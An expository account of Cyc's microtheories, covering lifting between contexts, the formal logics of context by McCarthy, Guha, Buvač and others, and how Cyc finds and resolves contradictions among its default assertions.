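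The method works badly when a microtheory has assumptions that *p* doesn't need. Suppose a builder had made "there are no vampires" a domain assumption of `RealWorldMt`. A mechanical lift would then produce "if there are no vampires, Whitby is in England". This is true but useless in `DraculaMt`, where there is a vampire. Lenat required a check that the two contexts' assumptions don't contradict each other before any lifted assertion is used, and this check would block the Whitby fact.

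Lenat therefore advised that most assertions in a microtheory should rely on most of its domain assumptions. If only a few assertions need a particular assumption, the builder can move them into a small microtheory of their own or write the assumption into each of them as an explicit condition. For Whitby, the builder could put the assertions that depend on the absence of vampires in their own microtheory and leave the geography without that assumption.

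### Rewriting the assertion's terms

Some assumptions change what the words in an assertion cover. Everyone mentioned in the infantry-combat microtheory `MilInfantryCombatMt` is male by default. Lenat supposed that the microtheory also contains the rule "almost everyone over 30 has a wife". "Everyone" there means male infantry soldiers. The wording of the lifted rule depends on which of those restrictions the target context shares:

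| Target context | Lifted rule |
|---|---|
| Military, without the assumption that people are male | Almost every man over 30 has a wife |
| Not military, but people are male by default | Almost every infantry soldier over 30 has a wife |
| Neither | Almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife |

In the formal version, the rule contains the condition `(isa ?x Person)`. To lift it into a military context without the male default, Cyc has to replace that condition with `(isa ?x MalePerson)`.

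A rule might lack such a condition. In a microtheory where everything mentioned is a person, a builder could write "if *x* is over 30, then *x* has a wife" without stating that *x* is a person. If Cyc lifted this rule unchanged into a context that includes animals and corporations, it could conclude that a forty-year-old corporation has a wife. The rule has no term to replace, so Cyc has to add a condition, either "*x* is a person" or, if the target also lacks the male default, "*x* is a man".

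When it isn't clear how to rewrite a rule, Lenat pointed out, you can always add the old assumptions to it unchanged, as conditions. The infantry rule then becomes, in part, "if (*x* is male if *x* is a person), and *x* is a person, and *x* is over 30, then *x* has a wife". This is clumsy but logically equivalent to the neat version, since the first two conditions together amount to "*x* is a male person". The *x* in the assumption has to be the same *x* as in the rule, because with the condition "if everybody is male", the rule would never apply in a context that included even one woman.

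A relation can also connect a different number of things in different contexts. Ramanathan V. Guha, the Cyc researcher who did most of the work of building contexts into the system, gave an example in emails with John McCarthy in February 1990. The emails are preserved as McCarthy and Guha's *some very preliminary comments on your ideas on lifting* (1990), titled after the subject line of McCarthy's reply. In the example, Fred is happy at his graduation. When the topic is obvious, `happy(Fred)` is enough. A more precise context would have `happy(Fred, FredsGraduation)`, and the most precise would name the fact that pleases Fred, `happy(Fred, graduate(Fred))`.

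To lift from the vaguest context, call it *v*, to the middle one, *m*, you have to fill in the missing argument. Guha proposed a function for the purpose:

ist(*v*, happy(*x*)) ≡ ist(*m*, happy(*x*, mainEvent(*x*, *v*)))

Here ist(*c*, *p*) means that *p* is true in context *c*, ≡ means "if and only if", and mainEvent(*x*, *v*) is the event that *x* is happy about in *v*. McCarthy suggested a simpler device, a relation that marks Fred's graduation as the focus of the whole context. Guha replied with the example of an alumni gathering where people describe how happy they were at their own graduations, which took place in different years. No single event is the focus for everyone, so the function has to depend on the person as well as the context.

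### Why the first version allowed only trivial lifting

From 1989 to 1991, Cyc had a simple theory of lifting but hardly used it. Lenat wrote that lifting took so much computation that the builders only ever permitted trivial special cases. Lenat didn't break down the computation, but the examples suggest what it involved. Before a nontrivial import, the system has to find the assumptions of C1 that C2 lacks, work out which of them the assertion relies on, check that the two sets of assumptions are consistent, and build the new sentence. The consistency check alone may never finish, because no general method can decide in every case whether a set of first-order sentences is consistent. The system would also have to do much of this before it could tell whether the assertion would help, since the missing premise might be in any microtheory. By contrast, inheritance along `genlMt` only requires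 following links.

People would also have had to write many axioms. Guha observed in the emails that no single axiom can specify how to lift a formula out of its context, so each pair of contexts needs its own. Yuret's count of over 500 microtheories in 1996 would give about 250,000 ordered pairs (500 × 499).

Guha had two ideas for reducing the work. One was to lift only ground formulas, which contain no variables, such as `(isa CountDracula Vampire)`. Guha couldn't think of good examples that needed more, and argued that if every formula in one theory were worth lifting into another, the builders should probably have merged the two. The other was to state axioms for whole classes of contexts, called context types. Conversations about Fred's happiness around the time of the graduation and around the time of Fred's wedding need separate contexts, because the missing argument has a different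 value in each. But the general axioms about happiness are the same in both, so builders should have to enter them only once. McCarthy was doubtful and wanted "to get by with just contexts". In Cyc as it developed, a general microtheory with several more specific ones below it does much of what Guha wanted from context types.

Lenat's 1998 redesign, which describes each context by its time, place and other features, was partly an attempt to make lifting cheaper.

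### Contexts as objects: McCarthy's notes

A lifting rule is a sentence about two contexts, so its language must be able to refer to contexts and express that something is true in one. McCarthy had been working on such a language since before Cyc existed. His draft *Notes on Formalized Contexts* (1986) lists his earlier notes, which go back to July 1976. The idea became widely known through his Turing Award lecture, published in 1987.

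The basic formula in *Reifying Context* (McCarthy, 1988) is holds(*p*, *c*), meaning "the sentence *p* holds in the context *c*". Watson is a doctor in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories and a psychologist in the context of the history of psychology. Dumbo is big in a context that compares him to mice and little in one that compares him to other elephants. To "reify" a context is to treat it as an object that names and variables can refer to. McCarthy thought linguists and philosophers could discuss context informally, but a robot that reasons about contexts in logic needs symbols for them.

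McCarthy also held that there is no universal context. You can make a sentence depend less on its setting, but its context can always be widened further. His notes of January 1989 show how a sentence needs more detail as its context widens. In a family conversation, "he's in the car" might be enough. In the context of Stanford's computer science department in the 1980s, which presupposes familiarity with cars but no particular car or person, the sentence has to identify Timothy McCarthy and John McCarthy's car. A still wider context might require details about which John McCarthy.

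The 1988 draft expressed this trade-off as an axiom:

holds(time-of(*p*, *t*), *c*) ≡ holds(*p*, time-of(*c*, *t*))

The left side states the time *t* in the sentence instead of the context, while the right side uses a context specific to *t*, so the sentence can leave the time out. For example, "The cat is on the mat at 2:02 p.m. on 10 January 1988" holds in the general context exactly when "the cat is on the mat" holds in the context of that minute.

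McCarthy's *Notes on contexts (for CYC)* (1990) applied this directly to the knowledge base. "Above" is a transitive relation, so if one thing is above a second, and the second is above a third, the first is above the third. In a formalism that tracks change, each of those three clauses needs an extra argument for the situation it describes. If the builder can leave situations out of the context, the axiom shrinks to `transitive(above)`.

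Guha's 1991 Stanford thesis, *Contexts: A Formalization and Some Applications*, grew out of the work on Cyc. It gave the formal account of Cyc's contexts and introduced the notation ist(*c*, *p*), which puts the context first. In *Notes on Formalizing Context* (McCarthy, 1993), McCarthy joked that Guha had written a dissertation "while I dithered". He adopted Guha's notation in place of his own because Guha had built it into Cyc and switching was easy for McCarthy.

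### A lifting axiom at work

The 1993 paper's main example takes the simple theory about blocks on a table and applies it where blocks move. McCarthy explicitly counted the simple theory as a microtheory. Call it *above-theory*. It contains two axioms and no mention of time:

- If *x* is on *y*, then *x* is above *y*.
- If *x* is above *y* and *y* is above *z*, then *x* is above *z*.

The application is a context *c* in which blocks can move, so "on" and "above" take a third argument for the situation. The formula on(*A*, *B*, *S*₀) means that block *A* is on block *B* in situation *S*₀. For each situation *s*, McCarthy introduced an intermediate context *c*₁(*s*) for what is true in that situation alone. Three lifting axioms, all true in *c*, connect them:

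(L1) on(*x*, *y*, *s*) ≡ ist(*c*₁(*s*), on(*x*, *y*))

(L2) above(*x*, *y*, *s*) ≡ ist(*c*₁(*s*), above(*x*, *y*))

(L3) ist(*above-theory*, *p*) → ist(*c*₁(*s*), *p*)

L1 and L2 translate between the versions with and without a situation. L3 makes everything in *above-theory* true in every situation. Now suppose *A* is on *B* in *S*₀. To prove that *A* is above *B* in *S*₀:

1. on(*A*, *B*, *S*₀) is true in *c*. This is the given fact.
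2. ist(*c*₁(*S*₀), on(*A*, *B*)) follows by L1.
3. Enter the context *c*₁(*S*₀). Inside it, you can write simply on(*A*, *B*).
4. By L3, the axiom "if *x* is on *y*, then *x* is above *y*" is also true in *c*₁(*S*₀).
5. From lines 3 and 4, above(*A*, *B*).
6. Leave the context and record the result as ist(*c*₁(*S*₀), above(*A*, *B*)).
7. above(*A*, *B*, *S*₀) follows by L2.

Only line 5 uses anything about blocks. The other steps move sentences between contexts. Entering a context resembles making an assumption in an ordinary proof ("suppose *c*; then *p*"), and leaving it resembles discharging the assumption ("so if *c*, then *q*"). But a context can contain infinitely many assumptions, only some of them written down, and it can also determine what words mean.

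In L3, the variable *p* stands for a whole sentence, but ordinary first-order logic has variables only for objects. McCarthy didn't resolve this difficulty. He mentioned several systems that allow the step, found disadvantages in all of them, and said he was more attached to the derivation than to any particular logic.

The same paper goes further than Cyc in two ways. First, sentences pass by default from more general contexts to more specific ones and back, unless something is abnormal about them. In Cyc, assertions pass only down the `genlMt` links. Second, since every ist formula is itself true only in some outer context, McCarthy wanted a system to be able to step outside any context it was in and relax that context's assumptions. Cyc's hierarchy, by contrast, stops at `BaseKB`. The words "on" and "above", for instance, assume gravity, yet people imagined weightlessness long before space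 travel, although Jules Verne got the details wrong. McCarthy called the question of when and how a program should take such a step entirely open.

### A propositional logic of ist

McCarthy's notes left open which sentences about contexts are valid whatever the contexts happen to contain. Buvac and Mason (1993), in *Propositional Logic of Context*, answered this for the simplest case, in which sentences have no internal structure except "and", "or", "not" and "if". They treated ist as a modality, an operator that attaches to a whole sentence in the way that "necessarily" or "Ann believes that" does. Each context has an operator of its own. The main axiom, which modal logicians call K, is

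ist(*c*, *p* → *q*) → (ist(*c*, *p*) → ist(*c*, *q*))

In English, if both *p* and "if *p* then *q*" are true in a context, then *q* is true there too. A companion rule, which corresponds to McCarthy's leaving a context, lets you assert from outside *c* that anything you can prove inside *c* is true in *c*.

K allows the proof that Count Dracula fears garlic if the rule about vampires and the fact about the Count are both true in `DraculaMt`. It doesn't let you combine *p* in one context with "*p* implies *q*" in another. A conclusion that crosses contexts needs a lifting axiom as an extra premise, which the logic doesn't supply. So if Cyc can no longer answer the garlic question after someone deletes a `genlMt` link, it is behaving correctly by this logic.

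Each context in Buvač and Mason's system also has its own vocabulary, the set of basic sentences that mean something there. This affects negation, as McCarthy's example of the maiden name of Holmes's mother shows. In the context of US legal history, where Holmes is the Supreme Court justice, the name is Jackson. In the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, it has no value, so neither "Holmes's mother was born a Jackson" nor its negation is true there. "It's not the case that *p* is true in *c*" is therefore weaker than "not-*p* is true in *c*", much as Cyc's "unknown" differs from "no".

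Buvač and Mason proved their system sound and complete, meaning that the provable formulas are exactly those true in all the models, the mathematical structures that give the formulas their meaning. They obtained similar results for several extensions of the system, and Buvač, Buvač and Mason (1995) published a further account of it. *Quantificational Logic of Context* (Buvač, 1996) added "every" and "some", for contexts as well as for ordinary objects. With these, one can write McCarthy's L1 and L2, which apply to every block and every situation, but L3 still needs a separate instance for each sentence *p*.

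These theorems give ist a precise meaning and rule out hidden inconsistencies in the logic itself, but they don't help a builder decide which lifting axioms are true or ensure that lifting takes little work.

### Local models: contexts without an outer language

In *Local Models Semantics, or contextual reasoning = locality + compatibility*, Ghidini and Giunchiglia (2001) built a rival account from two principles. Locality means that reasoning uses only part of what is potentially available, including only some of the inference procedures, and that part is the context. Compatibility means that the reasoning in different contexts must fit together.

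One of their two applications is reasoning from different viewpoints, illustrated by two people looking at a box from different sides. Seen from above, the box is a grid of two rows and three columns, and any of the six compartments can hold a ball. Neither person can judge depth, so the one looking from the short side sees two positions, left and right, while the other sees three, left, center and right. Each person's view is a context with its own language, and "there's a ball on the left" means something different in each.

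The first person has four possible views, because each of the two positions either shows a ball or doesn't. These are the local models of that context. The second person has eight. If the contexts were unrelated, there would be 4 × 8 = 32 combinations. But if one person sees a ball, the box isn't empty, so the other must see one too. That rules out the three combinations in which only the first person sees a ball and the seven in which only the second does, which leaves 22. These permitted combinations are the compatibility relation. It lets a reasoner infer "the second person sees a ball somewhere" from "the first person sees a ball on the left", although neither person's language mentions the other.

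Local models semantics differs from McCarthy's approach in where it places the connection between contexts. In the ist tradition, the connection is a sentence in some outer context, so a program can prove it, question it or derive other connections from it. In local models semantics, the connection is a constraint on combinations of local models. No outer context is required, and each context can keep its own language and way of reasoning.

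Cyc's language is closer to McCarthy's approach, as you would expect since Guha worked on both. Microtheories are terms in CycL, `ist` is one of its relations, and builders can state how two microtheories are related in the same language they use for facts about vampires. Microtheories also share one vocabulary, so `Vampire` is the same term in `DraculaMt` and `RealWorldMt`, whereas "left" means something different to each of the two people at the box. Ordinary question-answering in Cyc, however, is more like Ghidini and Giunchiglia's locality. Cyc reasons with the assertions visible from one microtheory, usually without any formula that contains `ist`, and a `genlMt` link acts as a standing constraint that whatever is true in the parent is true in the child. The first Cyc therefore had the `ist` notation but mostly used the part of the theory that both accounts share.

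### Does "context" name a single thing?

All of these logics assume that contexts are enough alike to obey common laws. Graeme Hirst, a computational linguist at Toronto, rejected this assumption in *Context as a Spurious Concept* (1997). He compared "context" to "stressor", which means anything that causes stress. A traffic jam, a headache or the number 666 can be a stressor for one person and not for another. You can identify a stressor only by finding out whether it causes stress, not by examining the thing itself, so there can't be a general theory of stressors. Hirst argued that a context is likewise whatever happens to constrain an interpretation, and that almost anything can do so.

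Hirst was thinking mainly of language. In the 1992 US presidential campaign, Ross Perot predicted that a trade agreement with Mexico would cause a "giant sucking sound" as jobs left the country. Three years later, Jesse Jackson used the phrase about young people going to prison, in an article on Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. The article hadn't mentioned Perot, so readers who recognized the phrase had to bring his remark into the context themselves. No one could have prepared a context for this in advance, together with the axioms for lifting sentences into it. Hirst also criticized Buvač's method of applying axioms about context to the sentence "Vanja is getting money at a bank" to work out which kind of bank it was. As far as Hirst could tell, the method depended on every other word in the sentence having a single meaning and would fail if "at" became "from".

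McCarthy had answered part of this in advance. In the 1988 draft, he says he was looking for a notion of context useful enough to build into robots, and asks critics to focus on its usefulness. He was not treating "context" as the name of a natural kind, a category that exists in the world, as gold does. The 1993 paper also predicts that research won't reach a unique conclusion about what context is. This reply works for a designer who only needs a tool, but it's weaker when the same tool is supposed to explain how people understand each other, which McCarthy sometimes also wanted.

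Hirst conceded most of what matters for Cyc, since he saw no problem with making axioms depend on a context so that people can state them at a convenient level of generality. He objected to extending this approach to language. Two databases that price jet engines on different assumptions about spare parts, one of McCarthy's examples, can each have a fixed context and a fixed lifting axiom, but a conversation can't. Lenat made a similar distinction a year later. He listed seven things that people share when they communicate, and the 1998 paper deals with two of them: general knowledge of the world and rules of thumb from common experience. He left the other five, such as the previous sentences and the speakers' history together, to a separate theory of conversation. Hirst's objection therefore counts against using ready-made microtheories to interpret text, and much less against using them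 to store assertions.

Patrick Hayes, an AI researcher who had worked with McCarthy on the logic of common sense, made a more technical objection. *Context Mereology* (Hayes, 2007) repeated a thesis from a 1997 paper, "Contexts in Context", that there is no useful single idea of context. The ist notation has been used for truth during a period of time, a person's beliefs, the contents of a document and events in an imaginary world. Hayes showed that these uses obey different laws.

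Even for time, "true in" has two meanings. After a long day of driving, someone can say "On April 30 I was in seven states". "I am in Texas" and "I am in Mississippi" were both true that day, but "I am in Texas and in Mississippi" never was. Here "true in" means true at some time during the day, whereas ist means true throughout it. If *p* and *q* are both true throughout a period, so is "*p* and *q*", but if each is true only at some time during the period, they may never be true together.

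Hayes then proved that, given six axioms, ist needs no special logic. You can treat a context as a set of points, like the moments in a day, and replace ist(*c*, *p*) with "*p* is true at every point in *c*". Every sentence is either true or false at a single point, so ordinary first-order logic is enough. The axioms suit periods of time. One is that whatever is true throughout a context is true throughout its parts, which makes sense for a year and its months. It's much less clear what a part of somebody's beliefs or of a fictional world would be. Another axiom is that no contradiction is true throughout a context, but people's beliefs and documents can contain contradictions.

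Cyc avoids this last problem by requiring, as Hayes noted, that each microtheory be internally consistent, since classical logic is of little use inside an inconsistent one. A microtheory therefore can't faithfully record someone's contradictory beliefs, and a builder has to divide them or leave some out. The other differences remain. A single relation, `genlMt`, connects microtheories about periods, novels and points of view, and it guarantees only that assertions pass downward. To infer more, such as "true in 1925" from "true in the 1920s", Cyc needs rules for each kind of context. Hayes similarly recommended distinguishing the kinds and writing axioms for each.

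### Contexts for the Semantic Web

Guha later applied the idea to a much larger and less orderly knowledge base, the Semantic Web, which is a project to publish data on the Web in a form that programs can combine. Its basic format, RDF, expresses information as triples of subject, property and object, such as "Whitby, is located in, England". A set of triples is called a graph, and any program can merge any two graphs. But publishers, like Cyc's early builders, don't share assumptions. One shop's "price" may include tax while another's doesn't, and a merged graph would mix the two.

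In 2004 Guha, Rob McCool and Richard Fikes proposed a context mechanism for this purpose, meant to be simpler than the logics developed in AI and just strong enough for combining data from different sources. Each source has a context. A program that combines sources sets up an aggregate context, which contains the lifting rules for bringing in their data. The simplest rule imports everything from a source. Others import selectively, translate terms or give one source priority over another where they conflict. A rule could, for example, add tax to the first shop's prices before comparing them. Lifting rules must be defined in the aggregate context that uses them, so each program supplies its own translations, and nobody has to write one for every pair of sources on the Web.

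*Named Graphs, Provenance and Trust* (Carroll, Bizer and colleagues, 2005) called this approach "overly complex" because it changed the semantics of RDF enough that programmers would have had to do significant new work on their existing systems. Hayes was one of the paper's four authors. Instead, the paper proposed naming each graph with a web identifier and adding nothing else to the logic. In its example, one graph contains Monica Murphy's name and email address, along with a statement that nobody may use that graph for marketing. A second graph names the first and gives its author and date. A program can use this information to decide which graphs to trust for its purpose, and merging those graphs only adds triples.

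Named graphs became part of SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF. Like a microtheory, a named graph is a bundle of statements that other statements can refer to. But it has no domain assumptions and no counterpart to `genlMt`, and the standard doesn't include lifting rules. If two graphs use "price" in different senses, the programmer who merges them has to notice the difference and write the conversion into the application.

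## How contradictions are kept apart, found and settled

The assertions in a microtheory can all agree with each other and still lead to a contradiction, because a question asked there also draws on everything above it in the hierarchy. The consistency condition therefore has to cover inherited assertions. With Th(*m*) again standing for everything that follows from what is visible from *m*, the condition is:

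> For every microtheory *m*, there is no sentence *p* such that Th(*m*) contains both *p* and not-*p*.

Local consistency does not require the knowledge base as a whole to be consistent, so `DraculaMt` can contain a vampire while `RealWorldMt` contains the assertion that there are none.

### Where contradictions can appear

If assertions have no exceptions, as in classical logic, whatever follows in a microtheory also follows in every microtheory below it. Contradictions therefore spread downward too, and a single one in `BaseKB` would make the entire knowledge base inconsistent. So if a microtheory is consistent, every microtheory above it is too, and you would only have to check the ones at the bottom to establish that the whole hierarchy was locally consistent.

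A careless assertion near the top of the microtheory hierarchy may go unnoticed for years. Suppose a builder asserts in `BaseKB` that nothing is both a social gathering and a conflict, and nothing there contradicts it. Later, another builder writes a microtheory about medieval tournaments, which were festivals where knights fought. The new microtheory inherits the assertion and is contradictory from the start, although its author has entered nothing false. Someone can fix this by moving the assertion to a lower microtheory, but must first find out which other microtheories rely on it.

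A contradiction between two branches appears only when some microtheory inherits from both, so a new `genlMt` link can create one even if nobody adds a fact about the world. Some contradictions appear only when three or more branches are combined. Suppose three witnesses to a theft each have their own microtheory. The first says the thief was Ann or Bob, the second says it wasn't Ann, and the third says it wasn't Bob. A detective's microtheory can inherit from any two of these without contradiction, but not from all three. Builders therefore can't find every contradiction by comparing microtheories two at a time. The 500 microtheories of 1996 made about 125,000 pairs, but over 20 million groups of three.

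### Why local consistency is an aim, not a guarantee

No program can correctly report, for every finite set of first-order sentences, whether the set is consistent. Such a program could also decide whether a conclusion *q* follows from some premises, because *q* follows exactly when the premises together with not-*q* are inconsistent. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no program can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows.

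If a set of first-order sentences is inconsistent, there is a finite proof of a contradiction, and a systematic search will eventually find it. If the set is consistent, the search may run forever, so after a week without a result you can't tell whether the set is consistent. You can prove some sets consistent by constructing a model, a mathematical structure in which all the sentences are true. But Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases* that most large sets of axioms have very large or infinite models, which makes this difficult or impossible. CycL goes beyond first-order logic, which makes the problem harder still.

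Yuret's *Microtheories* questioned whether consistency was worth the effort. It suggested that a program could store each entry with its author and date, and answer a question by listing all the conflicting entries with their sources. People don't start believing everything when two of their beliefs conflict. This approach would work well for looking things up. But if an answer needs three premises from three different people, the program also needs a way to determine which entries it may combine in one proof, which microtheories provide. Cyc does record who entered an assertion and when, according to Cycorp's glossary.

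### Checks when somebody enters an assertion

Since no program can do the full check, Cyc's software does several partial ones. The most basic one checks the types of a relation's arguments. Cycorp describes a checker that tests the grammar and meaning of a sentence whenever somebody asserts it, edits it or asks it as a question. The test of meaning uses argument constraints, which are assertions about what kind of thing may fill each position of a relation. For example, `(arg1Isa fears Animal)` requires the first argument of `fears` to be an animal. If a builder swapped the arguments and typed `(fears Garlic CountDracula)`, Cyc would reject the sentence.

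Declaring collections disjoint exposes a different mistake, putting one thing into two collections that can't overlap. The builders needed a way to do this without writing an assertion for every pair, since ten thousand kinds of living things make on the order of a hundred million pairs. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain that the builders used the biological classification of species and added a rule to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other. If somebody then enters the cartoon character Bullwinkle the Moose as a mouse, that entry conflicts with his being a moose.

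Another tool alerts the person entering an assertion to anything in the knowledge base that seems to contradict it. Suppose Cyc contains "Gustaf VI Adolf is king of Sweden" and somebody enters "Carl XVI Gustaf is king of Sweden". These conflict only because of a separate rule that a country doesn't normally have two kings at once. Lenat and Marcus consider the alert useful because it prompts the builder to work out the setting in which each assertion holds. Gustaf VI Adolf reigned until his death in September 1973, so each assertion belongs in a microtheory for its own period.

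How early a clash is found depends partly on the rules involved. Builders can mark a rule as "forward", so that Cyc applies it as soon as its conditions are met, or "backward", so that Cyc applies it only when answering a question. A new fact may trigger a forward rule and immediately produce a conclusion that conflicts with an existing assertion. A clash that depends on a backward rule can stay hidden until somebody asks a question that exposes it. Builders can also save questions as tests, but these catch only the clashes that affect their answers.

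Lenat and Marcus wrote that a person checks each assertion before it is added to Cyc, to see whether it is correct by default, whether it is general enough and which microtheories suit it best.

### Default-true assertions

Cyc holds most assertions default-true, meaning it accepts them unless there is a better argument against them. If it treated all its assertions as exceptionless, builders could hardly put any two everyday rules in the same microtheory. For example, the rule that you can see the nose of a person facing you would contradict the rule that you can't see anything in the dark.

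A builder can also mark an assertion as having no exceptions, which Cycorp calls "monotonically true". The name comes from monotonic logics, in which new premises never cancel an old conclusion. Default reasoning is non-monotonic, because you may have to withdraw "Ann can see Bob's nose" when you learn that the lights are out. An assertion can also be false by default or false without exception, which makes four possible truth values.

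Assertions without exceptions are rarer than you might expect. Lenat and Marcus give as examples the spelling of "misspell", the sum of two integers and the rules of chess. Even the rules of chess hold without exception only for a particular date, since the 75-move rule was added in 2014. "Every person has a biological mother, who is older" must have exceptions, because otherwise there would already have been infinitely many people.

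In practice, local consistency allows default arguments to reach opposite answers. This happens routinely, and Cyc has a procedure for choosing between them. If both arguments use only exceptionless assertions, Cyc has no basis for choosing, and a person has to find the mistake.

### How Cyc settles a conflict

Lenat's rule that you can see other people's noses but not their hearts can fail during heart surgery. Suppose that `EverydayLifeMt` contains the default "people can't see each other's hearts". A microtheory below it, `HeartSurgeryMt`, contains the default "a surgeon can see the heart of a patient whose chest is open". It also contains the facts that Ann is a surgeon and is operating on Bob, whose chest is open. These microtheories are made up for illustration, but the procedure follows Lenat and Marcus's description. If somebody asks in `HeartSurgeryMt` whether Ann can see Bob's heart:

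1. Cyc uses everything visible from `HeartSurgeryMt`, including the default it inherits from `EverydayLifeMt`.
2. It collects the arguments for each possible answer. The argument for "yes" uses the rule about surgeons. The argument for "no" uses the rule about people in general.
3. It compares the arguments by means of further rules about which kinds of argument to prefer. One of these is that a more specific argument beats a more general one. Surgeons looking at open chests are a small subset of people looking at people, so the rule about surgeons wins.
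4. It answers "yes" and can show every step of both arguments, along with the source of each assertion.

The default about hearts still holds in `EverydayLifeMt`. The hierarchy brought the two rules together because `HeartSurgeryMt` inherits from `EverydayLifeMt`, and Cyc settled the conflict by comparing the arguments.

An explicit exception only stops a rule from applying, while an opposing rule, such as the one about surgeons, supports the opposite answer. Lenat's umbrella rule, for example, has an exception for people without working arms. The exception gives no reason to think that they won't carry an umbrella, so the answer may be "unknown". Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. In Lenat and Marcus's example, teachers are typically sedentary, gym teachers are an exception, and a particular gym teacher may be an exception to that.

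Lenat and Marcus illustrate specificity with Fred, a Spaniard who lives in the Basque city of Vitoria. Suppose most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, while most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque. There are three arguments:

| Argument | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Few people in the world speak Basque | Fred doesn't speak Basque at home |
| Fred is a Spaniard | Fred mainly speaks Spanish at home |
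| Fred lives in Vitoria | Fred mainly speaks Basque at home |

The argument from Vitoria wins because it is the most specific, but its premise is false, since most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home. Preferring the most specific argument works well when all the premises are sound, but it also lets one mistaken assertion about a small group override a correct one about a large group.

Sometimes specificity doesn't help. In a standard puzzle about default reasoning, Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The two defaults give opposite answers about whether he was a pacifist, and neither is more specific because neither group contains the other. Lenat and Marcus list other preferences that people use, such as favoring recent arguments over stale ones and experts' arguments over novices'. A builder can also rank two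 assertions directly. Lenat's example was that people find exceptions to the assertion about noses more often than to the one about hearts. If no preference applies, the most useful thing a system can do is present both arguments.

### Withdrawing a conclusion when its premise goes

Cyc stores some of its conclusions, so deleting an assertion can leave behind others that no longer have any support. Cyc therefore uses a truth maintenance system, which records what supports each stored conclusion. An assertion that a person typed in has that entry as a support. A conclusion that Cyc drew has one or more deductions as supports, each of which lists the assertions it used. Cycorp calls the conclusions that rely on an assertion its dependents.

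Suppose Cyc has inferred and stored in `DraculaMt` that the Count is a person, because he is a nobleman, and that he needs sleep, because he is a person. The builder then decides that the title was fraudulent and deletes the assertion that the Count is a nobleman.

1. Cyc looks up the dependents of the deleted assertion and finds "the Count is a person".
2. The deduction behind that conclusion has lost a premise. No other support remains, so Cyc withdraws the conclusion.
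3. "The Count needs sleep" relied on his being a person, so Cyc withdraws that too.
4. "The Count is a vampire" stays, because somebody entered it directly.

If a builder had also typed in that the Count is a person, steps 2 and 3 would turn out differently. The conclusion that he is a person would still have one support, so both it and the conclusion about sleep would survive. Adding an exception to a rule can have the same effect as deleting a premise, because the rule no longer supports conclusions about the cases it excludes.

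Truth maintenance covers what is in the knowledge base, not the answers people have already received. A user who asked last week whether the Count needs sleep will still believe he does. Lenat and Marcus say a trustworthy AI system should handle this. In critical applications, such a system may need to contact people and retract what it told them.

### Why the builders dropped certainty numbers

Lenat illustrated the problem with the early Cyc's certainty numbers by asking how likely it is that you can see a person's nose but not their heart. We know only that the probability is high, so a figure as precise as 0.99982 is unjustified.

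The builders of expert systems had also learned to use the later decimal places to make one rule override another. Suppose a builder gives the nose rule 0.98 and the rule about darkness 0.99, so that darkness wins. A rule about night-vision goggles has to beat darkness, so it gets 0.995, and a rule about flat batteries gets 0.998. These numbers now only rank the rules and no longer measure how often each one holds. If a colleague working on something else gives a rule 0.997, it ranks above the rule about goggles, although nobody has ever compared the two. With 200,000 rules, there are about twenty billion pairs whose numbers can be compared, whether or not the comparison means anything, and dozens of people were making up the numbers.

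Cyc's builders replaced numerical certainty values with statements that one assertion is less likely than another. People need to enter these only where they have a reason to. Cyc still uses numbers where there are real statistics.

One drawback of this change is that Cyc lost a simple way to represent how doubt accumulates. Lenat and Marcus wrote that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all hundred were right would be only about 37%. Many steps are safer than that because they are true by definition, but Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that a long chain of steps that are each usually true can lead to an error. Preferring shorter arguments would help only when a shorter one existed.

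### What theorem provers found in exported axioms

Schulz and colleagues tested several large sets of axioms for contradictions, including an exported fragment of OpenCyc. They used E, a program that searches for proofs in first-order logic. E couldn't search a whole set at once, so their program selects smaller subsets. It picks a symbol, collects axioms that contain it, adds axioms that help to define the other symbols in those, and continues up to a limit. E then spends a few seconds looking for a contradiction in the subset. If it finds one, the full set is inconsistent too.

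Schulz and colleagues found two contradictions in the OpenCyc fragment. They found one when they started from the 200 rarest relations, and its proof used seven axioms. Two of these mixed up geographical subregions with a category of things that exist in time, which they called a clear mistake in Cyc itself. The proof of the other contradiction used twenty axioms. Two of them mixed temporal objects with physical parts, but it wasn't obvious that these were the cause.

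It's harder to say what this means for local consistency. Schulz and colleagues don't report which microtheories the axioms came from, and two microtheories are allowed to contradict each other if nothing inherits from both. First-order logic also has no defaults, so exporting axioms to it can turn two harmless defaults into a contradiction. But neither point is much of an excuse for the mistake about subregions, which concerns how to use a basic relation. Builders put that kind of assertion near the top of the hierarchy for everything else to inherit.

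Finding only two contradictions is also weak evidence that there were few. Schulz and colleagues measured how much their method misses using Mizar, a large library of computer-checked mathematics in which they had found no contradictions. They removed a necessary condition from over 6,000 of its statements and had E search for contradictions, correcting each faulty statement as soon as it turned up. E found 53 faulty statements in fifteen rounds, and a different prover, Vampire, then found another 29. Thousands remained in the test problems, although E could no longer find a contradiction in any of those problems.

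The program found contradictions in SUMO, another large ontology written largely by hand. They appeared in 653 subsets of SUMO's 55,588 axioms, and all of them involved one faulty definition of the union of two sets, which used "instance" where it needed "member". After Schulz and colleagues removed that definition, they found no more contradictions.

People had used both knowledge bases productively without noticing anything wrong. Some provers work by assuming the opposite of the statement to be proved and deriving a contradiction. Schulz and colleagues recommend checking that such a proof uses that assumption. If it doesn't, the contradiction was already in the axioms.

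### Are microtheories just expert systems again?

Yuret worried that dividing Cyc into microtheories might turn it back into a collection of expert systems. This worry can be tested on an example from Cyc's builders, the medical rule that patients have whatever they admit to having. In an expert system, the rule failed when patients lied or misunderstood, because the program contained nothing about communication.

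If a builder puts this rule into a microtheory for medical interviews, and that microtheory inherits from one about communication, Cyc can use the general conditions for a successful exchange to construct an argument that the patient misunderstood the question. The expert system couldn't do this because it had nothing to inherit from. But if the builder forgets the link, the rule is as isolated as it was in the expert system. The result is worse than an "unknown", because Cyc finds the argument that the patient has the disease but not the argument against it, and gives a wrong answer with no sign that anything is missing.

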